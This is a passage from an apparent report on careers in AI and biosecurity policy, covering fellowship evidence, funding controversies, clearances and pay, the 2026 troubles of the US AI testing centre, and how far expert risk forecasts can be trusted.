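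Many of Horizon's fellows could well have entered the field anyway. Horizon selects capable people who know a relevant technology and want to work in public service. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that a programme with Horizon's aims has to choose people willing to accept government pay in the long run. This is sensible if the aim is to staff the government, but it also means that the fellows were already unusually likely to stay in policy when their training began.

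A programme may change more careers even if a lower percentage of its participants stay in the field. AAAS's *Alumni Career & Peer Support Resources* reports that about half of each class remains in policy when the fellowship ends, a quarter return to their old field, and a quarter try something new. Many of these fellows are established scientists who could easily have stayed in research. If only 15 in 100 would otherwise have gone into policy, the fellowship has added 35 people to policy for every 100 fellows, slightly more than the 30 in the first example. Nobody has published the figures needed to make this comparison properly.

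Without the programme, somebody else might have filled the post. Suppose the 30 extra entrants all get permanent jobs, but 20 of those jobs would otherwise have gone to another qualified applicant. The offices have gained ten workers. In the other 20 posts, the benefit is the difference between the fellow and the runner-up, which might be large if the fellow understands AI and the runner-up does not, or close to nothing. The runner-up may also find other policy work. This is less of a problem during the placement itself, because an office with no money for another adviser would probably have left the work undone.

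The best way to estimate the missing number is to follow people who nearly got in. The People Lab, a research group at Harvard, has done this for public-sector fellowships in other fields. The group notes in *All Projects* that there is little rigorous evidence on how such programmes affect their participants. It used data from four of them, including Foster America, which works on child welfare, and Govern for America, which places graduates in state governments.

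The People Lab's *Getting your foot in the door* (2025) compares fellows with finalists who did not become fellows. It uses a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed over time. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 percent of each group worked in government beforehand, and that two years later 70 percent of fellows and 50 percent of finalists did. The fellows' share would have risen by 60 percentage points and the finalists' by 40, so the estimated effect would be 20 points. The People Lab reports an effect on government employment. It found no evidence that this effect arose from a difference in how many people had a job of any kind or were studying.

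This is much stronger evidence than a list of successful alumni. The groups still differ, though, because the selectors chose the fellows for qualities that might have helped them into government anyway. The result also may not apply to AI, where people with technical skills can earn much more outside government than most applicants for social-service posts can.

Horizon could run a similar study cheaply by asking its finalists two years later where they work. An even better test would be to rank applicants as usual, accept the clear favourites, and fill the remaining places at random from the ten or so applicants its selectors could hardly separate. A single year would yield too few people to prove much, but five years might give a useful answer.

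Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* is the most favourable outside assessment. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their donations, interviewed several current and former fellows and other people in American policy. All the fellows it interviewed felt that Horizon had influenced their decision to enter public service, and all planned to continue. Everyone who had finished the fellowship by then had stayed in policy or public service. Founders Pledge recommended Horizon as one of the best options for donors who want to support new talent in the field.

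Founders Pledge also acknowledged that it was too early to judge the fellowship's effect on people's careers with confidence. Its published assessment does not mention interviews with unsuccessful applicants, who could have said whether they found another way in. The fellows had good reason to think well of a programme that had paid their salaries. Their testimony is decent evidence that Horizon arranges placements competently, which the other interviewees confirmed, but weak evidence of how many fellows would be doing other work without the programme.

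None of these sources measures whether the fellows improved any decision. Zwetsloot expected many of the benefits to be "a little bit more nebulous and long-term", because they depend on government having enough people who can answer a policymaker's question about a new technology. He may well be right, but that makes it very hard to test whether the programme achieves its main purpose.

### How the routes arose

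The biological routes are older. D. A. Henderson, who had led the campaign to eradicate smallpox, founded a biodefence centre at Johns Hopkins University in 1998. In the autumn of 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, and five people died and 17 others fell ill. Officials now had urgent questions for centres like Henderson's, and the government had money for people who could answer them. Federal spending on biodefence rose several-fold over the next few years, and universities and think tanks expanded their research and teaching on the subject.

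Money and attention for biosecurity were uneven, because interest tends to fade between emergencies. Private donors filled some of the gaps. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation paid for much of the policy research in the 2000s and then withdrew. In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave the Johns Hopkins centre $16 million.

A second source of recruits appeared in the 2010s. 80,000 Hours, part of the effective altruism movement, began in Oxford in 2011 as a career-advice service for people who wanted to do as much good as possible. Over time it put more emphasis on AI and pandemics. Open Philanthropy, which also drew on effective altruism, funded both 80,000 Hours and research posts on these two subjects, so a student could follow the service's advice into a job paid for by the same donors.

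The AI routes grew quickly from 2019. According to Politico, CSET received $55 million from Open Philanthropy before its launch that year and another $42 million in 2021. While recruiting for CSET, Zwetsloot found few programmes he could recommend to technical people who wanted to enter policy, which gave him the idea for Horizon. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 made AI an urgent subject in Washington. In *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, written for the news site Semafor, Matsakis (2023) reported that by October 2023 several well-funded AI think tanks had opened there within months, most linked to effective altruism.

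When a field depends on a few donors, losing one can put many jobs at risk. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried financed, was giving large grants to people and organisations in the field. His company collapsed later that year and the fund dissolved. Anyone offered a grant-funded post has good reason to ask how long the money will last and who would pay next.

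### The dispute over who pays

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding, through Horizon, more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators who were leading work on AI legislation for the Senate majority leader each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, was drafting plans to license AI companies and had a fellow who had come directly from OpenAI.

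Among the critics quoted by Politico, Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that a focus on human extinction would distract lawmakers from biased systems, misinformation and threats to privacy. She added that licensing would entrench the few companies able to comply with it. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, argued that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. He described the programme as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress".

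Stretton's description is too strong, because a philanthropic foundation was paying the fellows, not an AI company. But the foundation had ties to the companies. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, though he promised to put any returns into philanthropy. An Open Philanthropy spokesman called the idea that money motivated its work "misguided" and argued that rules on the most powerful models would impose extra costs particularly on the largest companies.

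Horizon replied that the fellowship does not pursue particular policy goals or screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk, and that host offices decide what fellows do. Zwetsloot later told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon refuses money from donors who want to use the fellowship to influence specific policies. He did not answer when Politico asked what share of Horizon's funds came from Open Philanthropy. Politico also found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 which said that the fellowship would consider people who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks. It also said that "ideological diversity" was welcome and that no particular worldview was required. That wording was no longer on Horizon's page about the fellowship.

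Fortune (2023) retold Politico's story as one of covert influence. Politico's own article is milder, since it found many of the placements, and the Blumenthal fellow's earlier job at OpenAI, on Horizon's website. The source of the money for the salaries was harder to see. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, called for full disclosure. An office could do this easily by stating who pays a fellow whenever she works on a bill.

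Two years later, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* raised a similar objection about chip export controls, which many effective altruists support. One fellow had supported work on the controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another had researched them at the Bureau of Industry and Security. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill to put American buyers of advanced chips ahead of foreign ones. His office did not say whether the fellow had worked on the bill.

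The Washington Examiner shows that fellows worked where decisions were being made, but it doesn't show that they changed any. Banks and many other politicians had their own reasons for restricting chip sales to China. Horizon didn't favour one party, as the newspaper counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

A person close to Horizon told the newspaper that its fellows hold a wide range of views on export controls and effective altruism, and that some are sceptical of both. Some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI or against heavy regulation. This is good evidence that Horizon does not enforce a doctrine, but it does not show how common such views are. Horizon could find out by surveying fellows anonymously when they arrive and when they leave.

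A donor can influence policy without instructing anyone. By paying for advisers on AI and biosecurity, Open Philanthropy made it easier for offices to work on those subjects than on others, such as online fraud, for which they had to find their own staff. An office that accepts a free adviser is also likely to give the adviser's subject more attention. This seems a fair criticism of almost any privately funded fellowship, including those that scientific societies pay for. Zwetsloot partly agreed, telling Politico that government offices should ideally have their own permanent experts and that he hoped such fellowships would one day be unnecessary. Congress could end the dependence on donors by paying for the posts itself.

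### What newcomers learn to believe

The most detailed academic criticism concerns how people come to hold the field's ideas. The 2024 ethnography *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, argues that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future have merged into a single "AI safety epistemic community", with its own values and ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. Ahmed's colleagues were Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang, according to Princeton CITP's notice for her talk, *The Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*.

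They studied four activities that they say reinforce one another: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. A computer science student joins a campus group, reads the books it recommends, follows the forums and takes a job in the industry. She then notices that the community that shaped her career is also shaping what companies, journalists and governments think about AI. Forecasts give her reasons to think the problem is urgent, prizes reward work on it, and career advisers suggest where to apply.

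The student is hypothetical, though Ahmed and colleagues say her path closely resembles a real one. Their study explains how ideas spread better than it shows whether those ideas are true. A community can recruit through forums and prizes and still be right about a danger. The scientists who developed nuclear arms control were also an epistemic community, and they too placed members in government. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine rival groups, such as researchers who focus on present harms from AI, in depth, so they cannot say whether the AI safety community is more closed than others. Their article appeared in a special issue that was generally critical of the AI industry's power, as Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* describes.

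Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers worried about existential risk escaped academia's faults by building an intellectual world outside universities, but may also have lost some of its strengths. One of those strengths is independent checking. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten papers on making AI systems behave as intended. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none cited a replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim. The sample is small and Navaie judged every paper himself, so the result is only a reason to look further. It also concerns technical research, not policy training.

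A newcomer who reads in a career guide that AI is the most pressing problem, then hears the same from a course instructor and a fellowship mentor, may have met the same argument each time. She could test it by asking the guide's writers, the instructor and the mentor for the best criticism they know, or by spending her first placement in an office where most people work on other problems.

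## What do citizenship, clearance, party and pay rule out?

Governments reserve many posts in this field for their own citizens, for people who can obtain a security clearance, or for supporters of the party in power, however well trained other applicants are. Many of the remaining posts pay far less than a technology company would.

### How a security clearance works

A security clearance is official permission to see classified information. In the United States, people can't apply for one on their own. A government agency, or a contractor that does classified work, must first choose someone for a job that needs a clearance and then sponsor them. A student therefore can't get one in advance as a credential, although people who already hold one appeal to employers because they can start sooner.

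The applicant fills in a long questionnaire about where she has lived, worked and studied, usually over the past ten years. It also asks about relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts, drug use and arrests. Investigators compare her answers with credit, court and police records. For a Top Secret clearance, the highest of the three levels, they also interview her and people who know her, such as neighbours and former colleagues. Some intelligence agencies add a polygraph test. An official then weighs the results against 13 published guidelines.

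In late 2024, excluding the slowest tenth of cases, a Secret clearance took four to five months on average and a Top Secret clearance about eight. A fellow who waited eight months of a 12-month placement for a Top Secret clearance would have four months left for classified work. Agencies can sometimes grant an interim clearance while the investigation continues.

Serious debt is among the most common reasons for refusing a clearance, because a person short of money may be easier to bribe. Recent drug use, criminal conduct and close ties to foreigners also cause problems, and long stays in China can lead to extra questions. Few of these automatically disqualify an applicant, though by law a current user of illegal drugs cannot hold a clearance. Someone who tried cannabis as a student and says so will often pass, but lying about it could disqualify her. Seeing a counsellor does not count against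 an applicant.

Only American citizens can hold a full clearance, and most federal agency jobs require citizenship whether or not they involve secrets. However, plenty of governance work is unclassified, including most legislation, technical standards and public-health planning.

### Appointees and career officials

An American president fills about 4,000 posts with political appointees, roughly 1,300 of whom need the Senate's approval. The appointees range from cabinet secretaries to junior advisers in their twenties. The White House personnel office favours people who have worked for the campaign or the party, and it may reject a candidate who once worked for a senator from the other party. When the other party wins the presidency, many appointees move to think tanks until their own party returns to power.

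Career civil servants compete for their posts, and the law forbids agencies to choose them by party, but that protection has weakened. In May 2025 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring rules, told agencies to ask most applicants how they would advance the president's executive orders. It later made the answer optional. A rule it finalized in February 2026 lets the president remove most protection against dismissal from an estimated 50,000 career posts that influence policy.

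New officials are especially exposed to dismissal because they start with a probationary period of one or two years. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the US AI Safety Institute* reports that virtually all the institute's staff were probationary in early 2025, when the administration was looking for people to dismiss. The institute escaped those dismissals, but any new office is vulnerable in the same way because most of its staff are recent hires.

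Britain has far fewer political posts. Ministers bring in a little over a hundred special advisers across the whole government, and almost everyone else stays after an election.

### What the jobs pay

| Post | Annual pay | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Technical civil servant, United States | At most $195,200 in 2025 and $197,200 in 2026 | The salary ceiling for most federal staff |
| Horizon fellow at an agency or think tank | $130,000, or $78,000 for a junior fellow | Base salary offered in 2026 |
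| Technical post at the UK AI Security Institute | About £65,000 to £145,000 in 2025 | Salary, including a technical allowance |
| Software engineer at a leading AI company | More than $500,000 | Median pay, usually including shares |

The company figure comes from *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. The figure is approximate because it relies on pay that employees report to a website. By that estimate, an engineer who left such a job for two years at the top federal salary would give up about $600,000 before tax. Bonuses would make up only a little of the loss, because in 2025 salary and awards together could not normally exceed $250,600.

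Ethics rules can cost a new official more than the lower salary does. Officials generally have to sell shares in companies that their work could affect. An early employee of an AI company might have most of her wealth in its shares, and she would have to sell them before she could evaluate its models for the government.

### A year at the American testing centre

The Commerce Department's AI testing centre had trouble with both money and politics in 2026. In the autumn its name changed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Executive Gov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* explains that President Trump ordered federal agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

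Congress gave the centre $10 million for 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. If a specialist costs $350,000 a year, including benefits and office costs, that budget would pay for 28 and leave almost nothing for computing. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the year's total at about $15 million because it includes half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund.

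In April, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director, but he held the post for only four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* relays a *Washington Post* report that the White House had Burns removed once it realised he had worked at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. The experience that qualified him to judge AI models also made him politically unacceptable. A candidate from another leading laboratory could face the same problem if their former employer falls out with the government.

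His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He resigned in July, and NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reports that the administration gave no reason. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that he had held the post for three months and that Arvind Raman took over as acting head. Raman was already the full-time director of the centre's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had announced his confirmation only that month (NIST, 2026).

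The centre also had little say in the year's biggest decision about AI models. In June the government blocked Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, for nearly three weeks. The centre had apparently tested the technology a few days earlier, and Fall was briefed on what it could do. But according to Transformer, the decision came out of a contest among people with access to the president, such as his chief of staff and the Treasury secretary, and the evaluations seem to have had little influence. Also in June, the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of security flaws across the government, and left the centre out.

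By October the White House wanted closer control. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move there and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. An official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) cites two former officials who said in November that CAISSI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. It adds that the centre still had no permanent head and was still not publishing. Cairncross left that month, and Free Press Journal's *White House Appoints Former Unilever Cybersecurity Chief Kirsten A. Davies* names his acting replacement.

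Supporters of the new arrangement think it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that the White House will soften or suppress findings that embarrass it or the industry. Both could be right, because reporting directly to the president's advisers makes an evaluator's findings more likely to be read but leaves the evaluator with less protection if the advisers dislike them. An informal arrangement also depends on who holds the senior posts, as Cairncross's departure shows.

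### Why the British institute has more influence

The UK AI Security Institute has a much larger budget than CAISSI. The Associated Press calculates that CAISSI's $10 million is about one-eighth of it, while Transformer, using its higher figure for CAISSI, says the British institute has almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million a year. The British institute also has more than three times CAISSI's staff. Its top advertised technical salary is around $190,000 at recent exchange rates, close to the American ceiling, so low pay can't be the only reason CAISSI is small.

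Neither the institute nor CAISSI has legal power over AI developers. The institute's advantage is its connections. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 it took an interim director from GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to other regulators' work.

Transformer also reports that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their 2026 models list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI, the American centre. This is limited evidence, because companies choose what to publish and CAISI may have reported flaws privately. Transformer says CAISI has some of the best technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving,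 which supports many groups that want stronger AI oversight, so Transformer's case for a bigger CAISI deserves some caution. The Associated Press separately reported the halt in publishing.

Elsewhere in the Commerce Department, people who enforce chip export controls describe a similar problem. In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, a former official says that enforcement officers found suspicious activity at sites in South-East Asia that had received Nvidia chips, and that their superiors did nothing. Officials could have put the companies on the Entity List, which restricts what foreign firms may buy from the United States. The four former officials who spoke to CBS News are anonymous and may have grievances, but one of their claims can be checked against the government's official journal, which shows no additions to the list for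 more than a year after 9 October 2025, the first gap of that length since 2008.

In both American cases, capable people did the technical work and somebody else decided whether to use it. More training for the evaluators or enforcement officers would have made little difference. Applicants to such an office could ask in the interview who receives its reports, whether it may publish them, and what happened after its last serious finding.

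### Proposals for repair

Officials set up the centre, so other officials can shrink or move it. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill from Republican Representative Jay Obernolte, would establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year. A House committee approved the bill unanimously in June. Obernolte has said the centre needs about $100 million. FedScoop reports that he proposed that sum in an amendment and withdrew it, while Transformer says a House rule capping new spending was an obstacle.

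Even $20 million would not be certain, because an authorisation only permits spending and Congress has to provide the money in a separate law. The bill will also lapse if both chambers do not pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November, according to Novak's *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*. That need not hurt the proposal, since the committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, had said she would support the $100 million.

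A statute would make the centre harder to abolish but would not by itself make anyone act on a test result. The Great American AI Act, another draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would also have the centre license private auditors and would require the largest developers to use one. The developers could still ignore the auditor's recommendations.

Kratsios told Congress that the government should recruit talented people for "tours of duty", fixed terms after which they return to industry. In December 2025 the Office of Personnel Management announced such a programme, the US Tech Force, with places for about 1,000 technologists to serve for one or two years. It drew more than 35,000 expressions of interest in a month. This is some evidence that low pay does not deter everyone, though registering interest is much easier than accepting a pay cut.

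The America First Policy Institute proposes adding a reserve of specialists who work for the government for up to 130 days a year and keep their private jobs. This would suit an engineer who helps an agency choose software, but it would be a poor way to staff CAISSI, because a specialist there might spend part of the year testing models made by her own employer or its rivals. The institute also wants special pay. The government can already exempt some critical posts from the salary ceiling, and Congress could let each agency hire up to 20 AI experts on terms the Pentagon uses for a few specialists.

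These ideas have support across the political spectrum. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes an enlarged centre with its own high-security computing. *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), from City Journal, the magazine of a free-market think tank, also argues that the centre needs more capacity. But the supporters have different aims, and the America First Policy Institute mainly wants the government to adopt AI faster and to remove rules that slow the industry.

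### The case against a large in-house staff

Some people doubt that the government should employ many evaluators. In the White House accord of September 2026, leading developers agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. The Townhall opinion article *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) argues that, without a new agency or new regulations, these evaluators could also check a further promise to spend at least 75 percent of computing power on serving users. Outside groups can pay more and hire faster than the government. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has suggested an industry-led body modelled on the one that supervises American stockbrokers.

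The events of 2026 lend this view some support. In August, METR published its findings on the Hugging Face attack while the administration was keeping CAISSI's assessments private. The administration could have silenced a large government staff just as easily.

But companies still control what outside evaluators see, and outsiders usually cannot use classified intelligence, such as information about how a foreign government plans to steal a model. Officials who receive an evaluator's report also need someone who can tell whether the test was any good. The argument is a reason not to try to match the companies' own research teams, which no government salary scale could do, but it is not a reason to avoid employing a few dozen people who can rerun an important test and explain the result to a minister.

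### Routes for people who are not US citizens

Foreigners can do some of this work in the United States, mainly at universities, companies and think tanks that can sponsor a visa. State programmes may add a few openings. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* describes a testing centre at Binghamton University that more than 80 scientists will contribute to. For now, the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly.

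Employers elsewhere have citizenship rules of their own.

| Employer or programme | Who can usually apply | A common obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | British and Irish citizens, many Commonwealth citizens, and others case by case | Security vetting is harder without several years' residence in Britain |
| European AI Office | Citizens of EU countries | Many contracts last six years at most |
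| UN Young Professionals Programme | Graduates aged 32 or under from countries with too few UN staff | The list of countries changes every year |
| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | Citizens of member states | Most staff must leave after seven years |

In Britain, as in the United States, an employer has to sponsor a candidate's vetting. Investigators generally want about five years of residence in Britain for the ordinary level, Security Check, and about ten for the highest level. A foreign engineer who has just arrived may therefore get a job at the institute but be unable to join its most sensitive projects.

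The European AI Office can offer staff a role in enforcement, which neither CAISI nor the British institute can. Since August 2026 the European Commission, which the office is part of, has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose AI models, evaluate the models and impose fines. It is too early to tell how firmly the Commission will use these powers. Applicants normally need a good command of two EU languages. British citizens have been ineligible since the UK left the EU, unless they also hold an EU passport.

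International organisations don't require an American clearance, but they are short of money. In late 2025 the World Health Organization expected to lose nearly a quarter of its staff by mid-2026. One way in is the Junior Professional Officer scheme, under which a government pays for a young person to work at a UN body for two or three years. Most governments pay only for their own citizens, though a few, including the Netherlands, also sponsor people from poorer countries.

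In Africa, the ILINA Program in Nairobi runs research fellowships on AI safety and governance. The African Field Epidemiology Network, based in Kampala, supports field epidemiology programmes in many countries. Trainees in these programmes often stay with their own health ministry, so they do not have to emigrate or find a sponsor abroad.

Thailand has trained field epidemiologists since 1980 and accepts trainees from neighbouring countries. Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India have each created an AI safety institute or a similar body. Nanyang Technological University hosts Singapore's institute, which gives foreign researchers an academic route into it. Most of these bodies are small, and the Japanese and Korean ones do much of their work in the national language.

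## How far can expert judgement about these risks be relied on?

A ministry that hires an expert still has to decide which of her judgements to rely on. Nobody has experienced enough AI disasters or engineered pandemics to learn to predict them, so a forecast of either deserves a different kind of trust from a virologist's opinion on why a laboratory culture died.

### When experience produces sound intuition

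*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) sets out when to trust a professional's quick judgement. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options. The two psychologists expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed. Both regard skilled intuition as a form of recognition, in which something in the situation matches a pattern in memory and that pattern supplies the answer.

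Expert judgement can be trusted under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that the signs an expert notices are a reliable guide to what happens next, and the expert must have learned those signs through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. A regular environment can still involve luck, as in poker, where good players lose many hands.

An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold. Kahneman once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt that he understood each one. Figures from the officer school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt that he understood the candidates.

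A virologist who works in the lab meets both conditions. She grows similar cells every week, and a contaminated culture dies or recovers within days. Her guess about what went wrong deserves considerable weight, even if she can't fully explain it.

An outbreak investigator meets these conditions for common outbreaks. She may have traced dozens of food poisonings, and she usually learns from laboratory results within weeks whether she suspected the right dish. But deliberate attacks are so rare that she has probably never seen one. After the salad-bar attack in The Dalles, epidemiologists suspected the food handlers and didn't learn they were wrong for about a year.

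A China analyst gets fairly quick feedback when she predicts which ministry will write the rules that follow a party decision. If she predicts what the leadership will do about AI in ten years, she may wait that long to find out whether she was right, and by then so much else will have changed that she may learn little from the result. Kahneman and Klein warn that success at short-term judgements can make intelligence analysts overconfident about long-term ones.

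An AI policy adviser can learn from experience how a committee treats amendments, but her judgement is least reliable on the most important question, which is whether a safety rule prevents disaster. If she backs a rule and no disaster follows, she can credit the rule while her opponent concludes that there was never any danger, and neither can tell from the outcome who is right.

Kahneman and Klein call this unevenness "fractionated expertise" and consider it normal. Larrick and Feiler write in *Expertise in Decision Making* that researchers have agreed since the 1990s that expertise in decision-making exists but develops only under specific conditions. An employer should therefore ask what an expert has had the chance to learn, as well as how long she has worked in the field.

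### Forecasting politics

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of political experts. From the 1980s he asked 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living to put probabilities on future events. Most questions offered three outcomes, such as a country's defence spending rising, falling or staying about the same. By 2003 he had collected more than 80,000 probability estimates, which he analysed in a 2005 book.

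On average, the experts did no better than someone who gave every outcome the same probability. Specialists in a region were hardly more accurate about it than experts from other fields. People who drew on many ideas did better than those who explained everything with one theory, but statistical models were more accurate than either group. Kahneman and Klein summarise the result by saying that the experts made long-term forecasts no better than untrained newspaper readers did. They infer that such forecasting is "simply impossible" because history is too complex.

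That conclusion is too strong for shorter periods. Between 2011 and 2015, IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, ran a forecasting tournament on world events. Most questions had answers within a year. Tetlock and his colleague Barbara Mellers recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned some of them to about an hour of training in techniques such as starting from how often similar events have happened. The training improved accuracy by roughly 10 percent. The researchers also put the most accurate forecasters into teams together, and they stayed well ahead in later years, so luck alone is unlikely to explain their success.

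These people became known as superforecasters. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the label covers the most accurate 2 percent in a given year of the IARPA tournament, along with top performers on a later public forecasting site. They earned it on questions that were resolved soon after, so it doesn't guarantee they can forecast as far ahead as 2100.

### The 2022 tournament on existential risks

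In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, ran a four-month tournament with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Participants forecast alone, then in teams, and could earn money by persuading others. The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction as the human population falling below 5,000.

The table combines medians from three sources: the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, and an article on biology that the institute wrote with the researcher Bridget Williams.

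| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts in the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by a pathogen | 0.012% | 1.01% |

The experts' estimate was about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and about 84 times for pathogens. The pathogen comparison is based on only seven experts. Fourteen had started the tournament, eight of them graduate students, and Williams warns that they are unlikely to represent the field. The institute had recruited partly through groups concerned with existential risk. About 42 percent of all the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, according to a passage from the full study that a reader quoted under the announcement.

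The two groups gave fairly similar answers about specific routes to a biological disaster, such as laboratory leaks and biological weapons. Williams suggests that one or both groups may have failed to connect their overall estimate with their estimates for specific routes. Alternatively, the experts may have been thinking of a route the questions left out, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen.

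Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on how the question is asked. In a related survey, members of the public gave extinction estimates about a million times lower when they answered in odds ("1 in so many") than in percentages. An institute employee thought the format would affect experts and superforecasters less, but nobody had tested this on them. The gap between 0.012 and 1.01 percent may therefore partly reflect how comfortable each group was with small numbers.

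Discussion changed few forecasters' minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people looked for evidence to confirm their views when there was little risk of being proved wrong. Those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons, so their general outlook may have influenced their forecasts as much as their knowledge of any one subject.

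### Errors in both directions

Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines 38 of the 172. Both the experts and the superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. On average, the experts had given a 24.6 percent probability to the results that models later achieved on four tests of AI progress, and the superforecasters had given 9.7 percent. The experts had given an 8.6 percent probability to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and the superforecasters 2.3 percent.

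The experts' forecasts about AI were more accurate than the superforecasters', but this may reflect a general tendency to expect faster change rather than a better understanding of AI. The experts also expected more progress than the superforecasters in two climate technologies, and there they were less accurate. For example, the median expert predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the median superforecaster predicted $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

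The ranking was different in two earlier contests to forecast AI test results, which the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021. Forecasters underestimated progress and experts underestimated it even more, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). So it is unclear which group forecasts AI better, but both have repeatedly guessed too low. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute said that recent test results suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

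The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar error in biology. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), it surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. Most participants thought AI would not do this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model did it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

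After o3 had passed the test, the institute surveyed another 77 experts and superforecasters. Their median estimate of the annual risk of a similar epidemic was still 0.3 percent, not the 1.5 percent forecast earlier for that situation. They were different people from the first group, and some may not have known about o3's result. Even so, a forecast of what the risk would be if something happened seems a weak guide to what experts will believe once it has happened.

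The 77 respondents in the later survey also forecast the results of the Boston trial, in which chatbots gave novices no clear advantage in the laboratory. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that most forecasts were too high. The 17 virologists did worst. Their median forecast was that 40 percent of novices with chatbots and 30 percent without would complete the three main tasks, while the superforecasters' was 16 and 8 percent. The actual figures were 5.2 and 6.6 percent. The groups of forecasters were small, so the differences between them could be due to chance.

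The virologists were more wrong about novices than about chatbots. They expected a chatbot to raise the success rate by only a third, whereas the superforecasters expected the rate to double. Kahneman and Klein point out that skilled people are often unaware of the cues that guide them, so a virologist may easily forget how much a beginner would miss.

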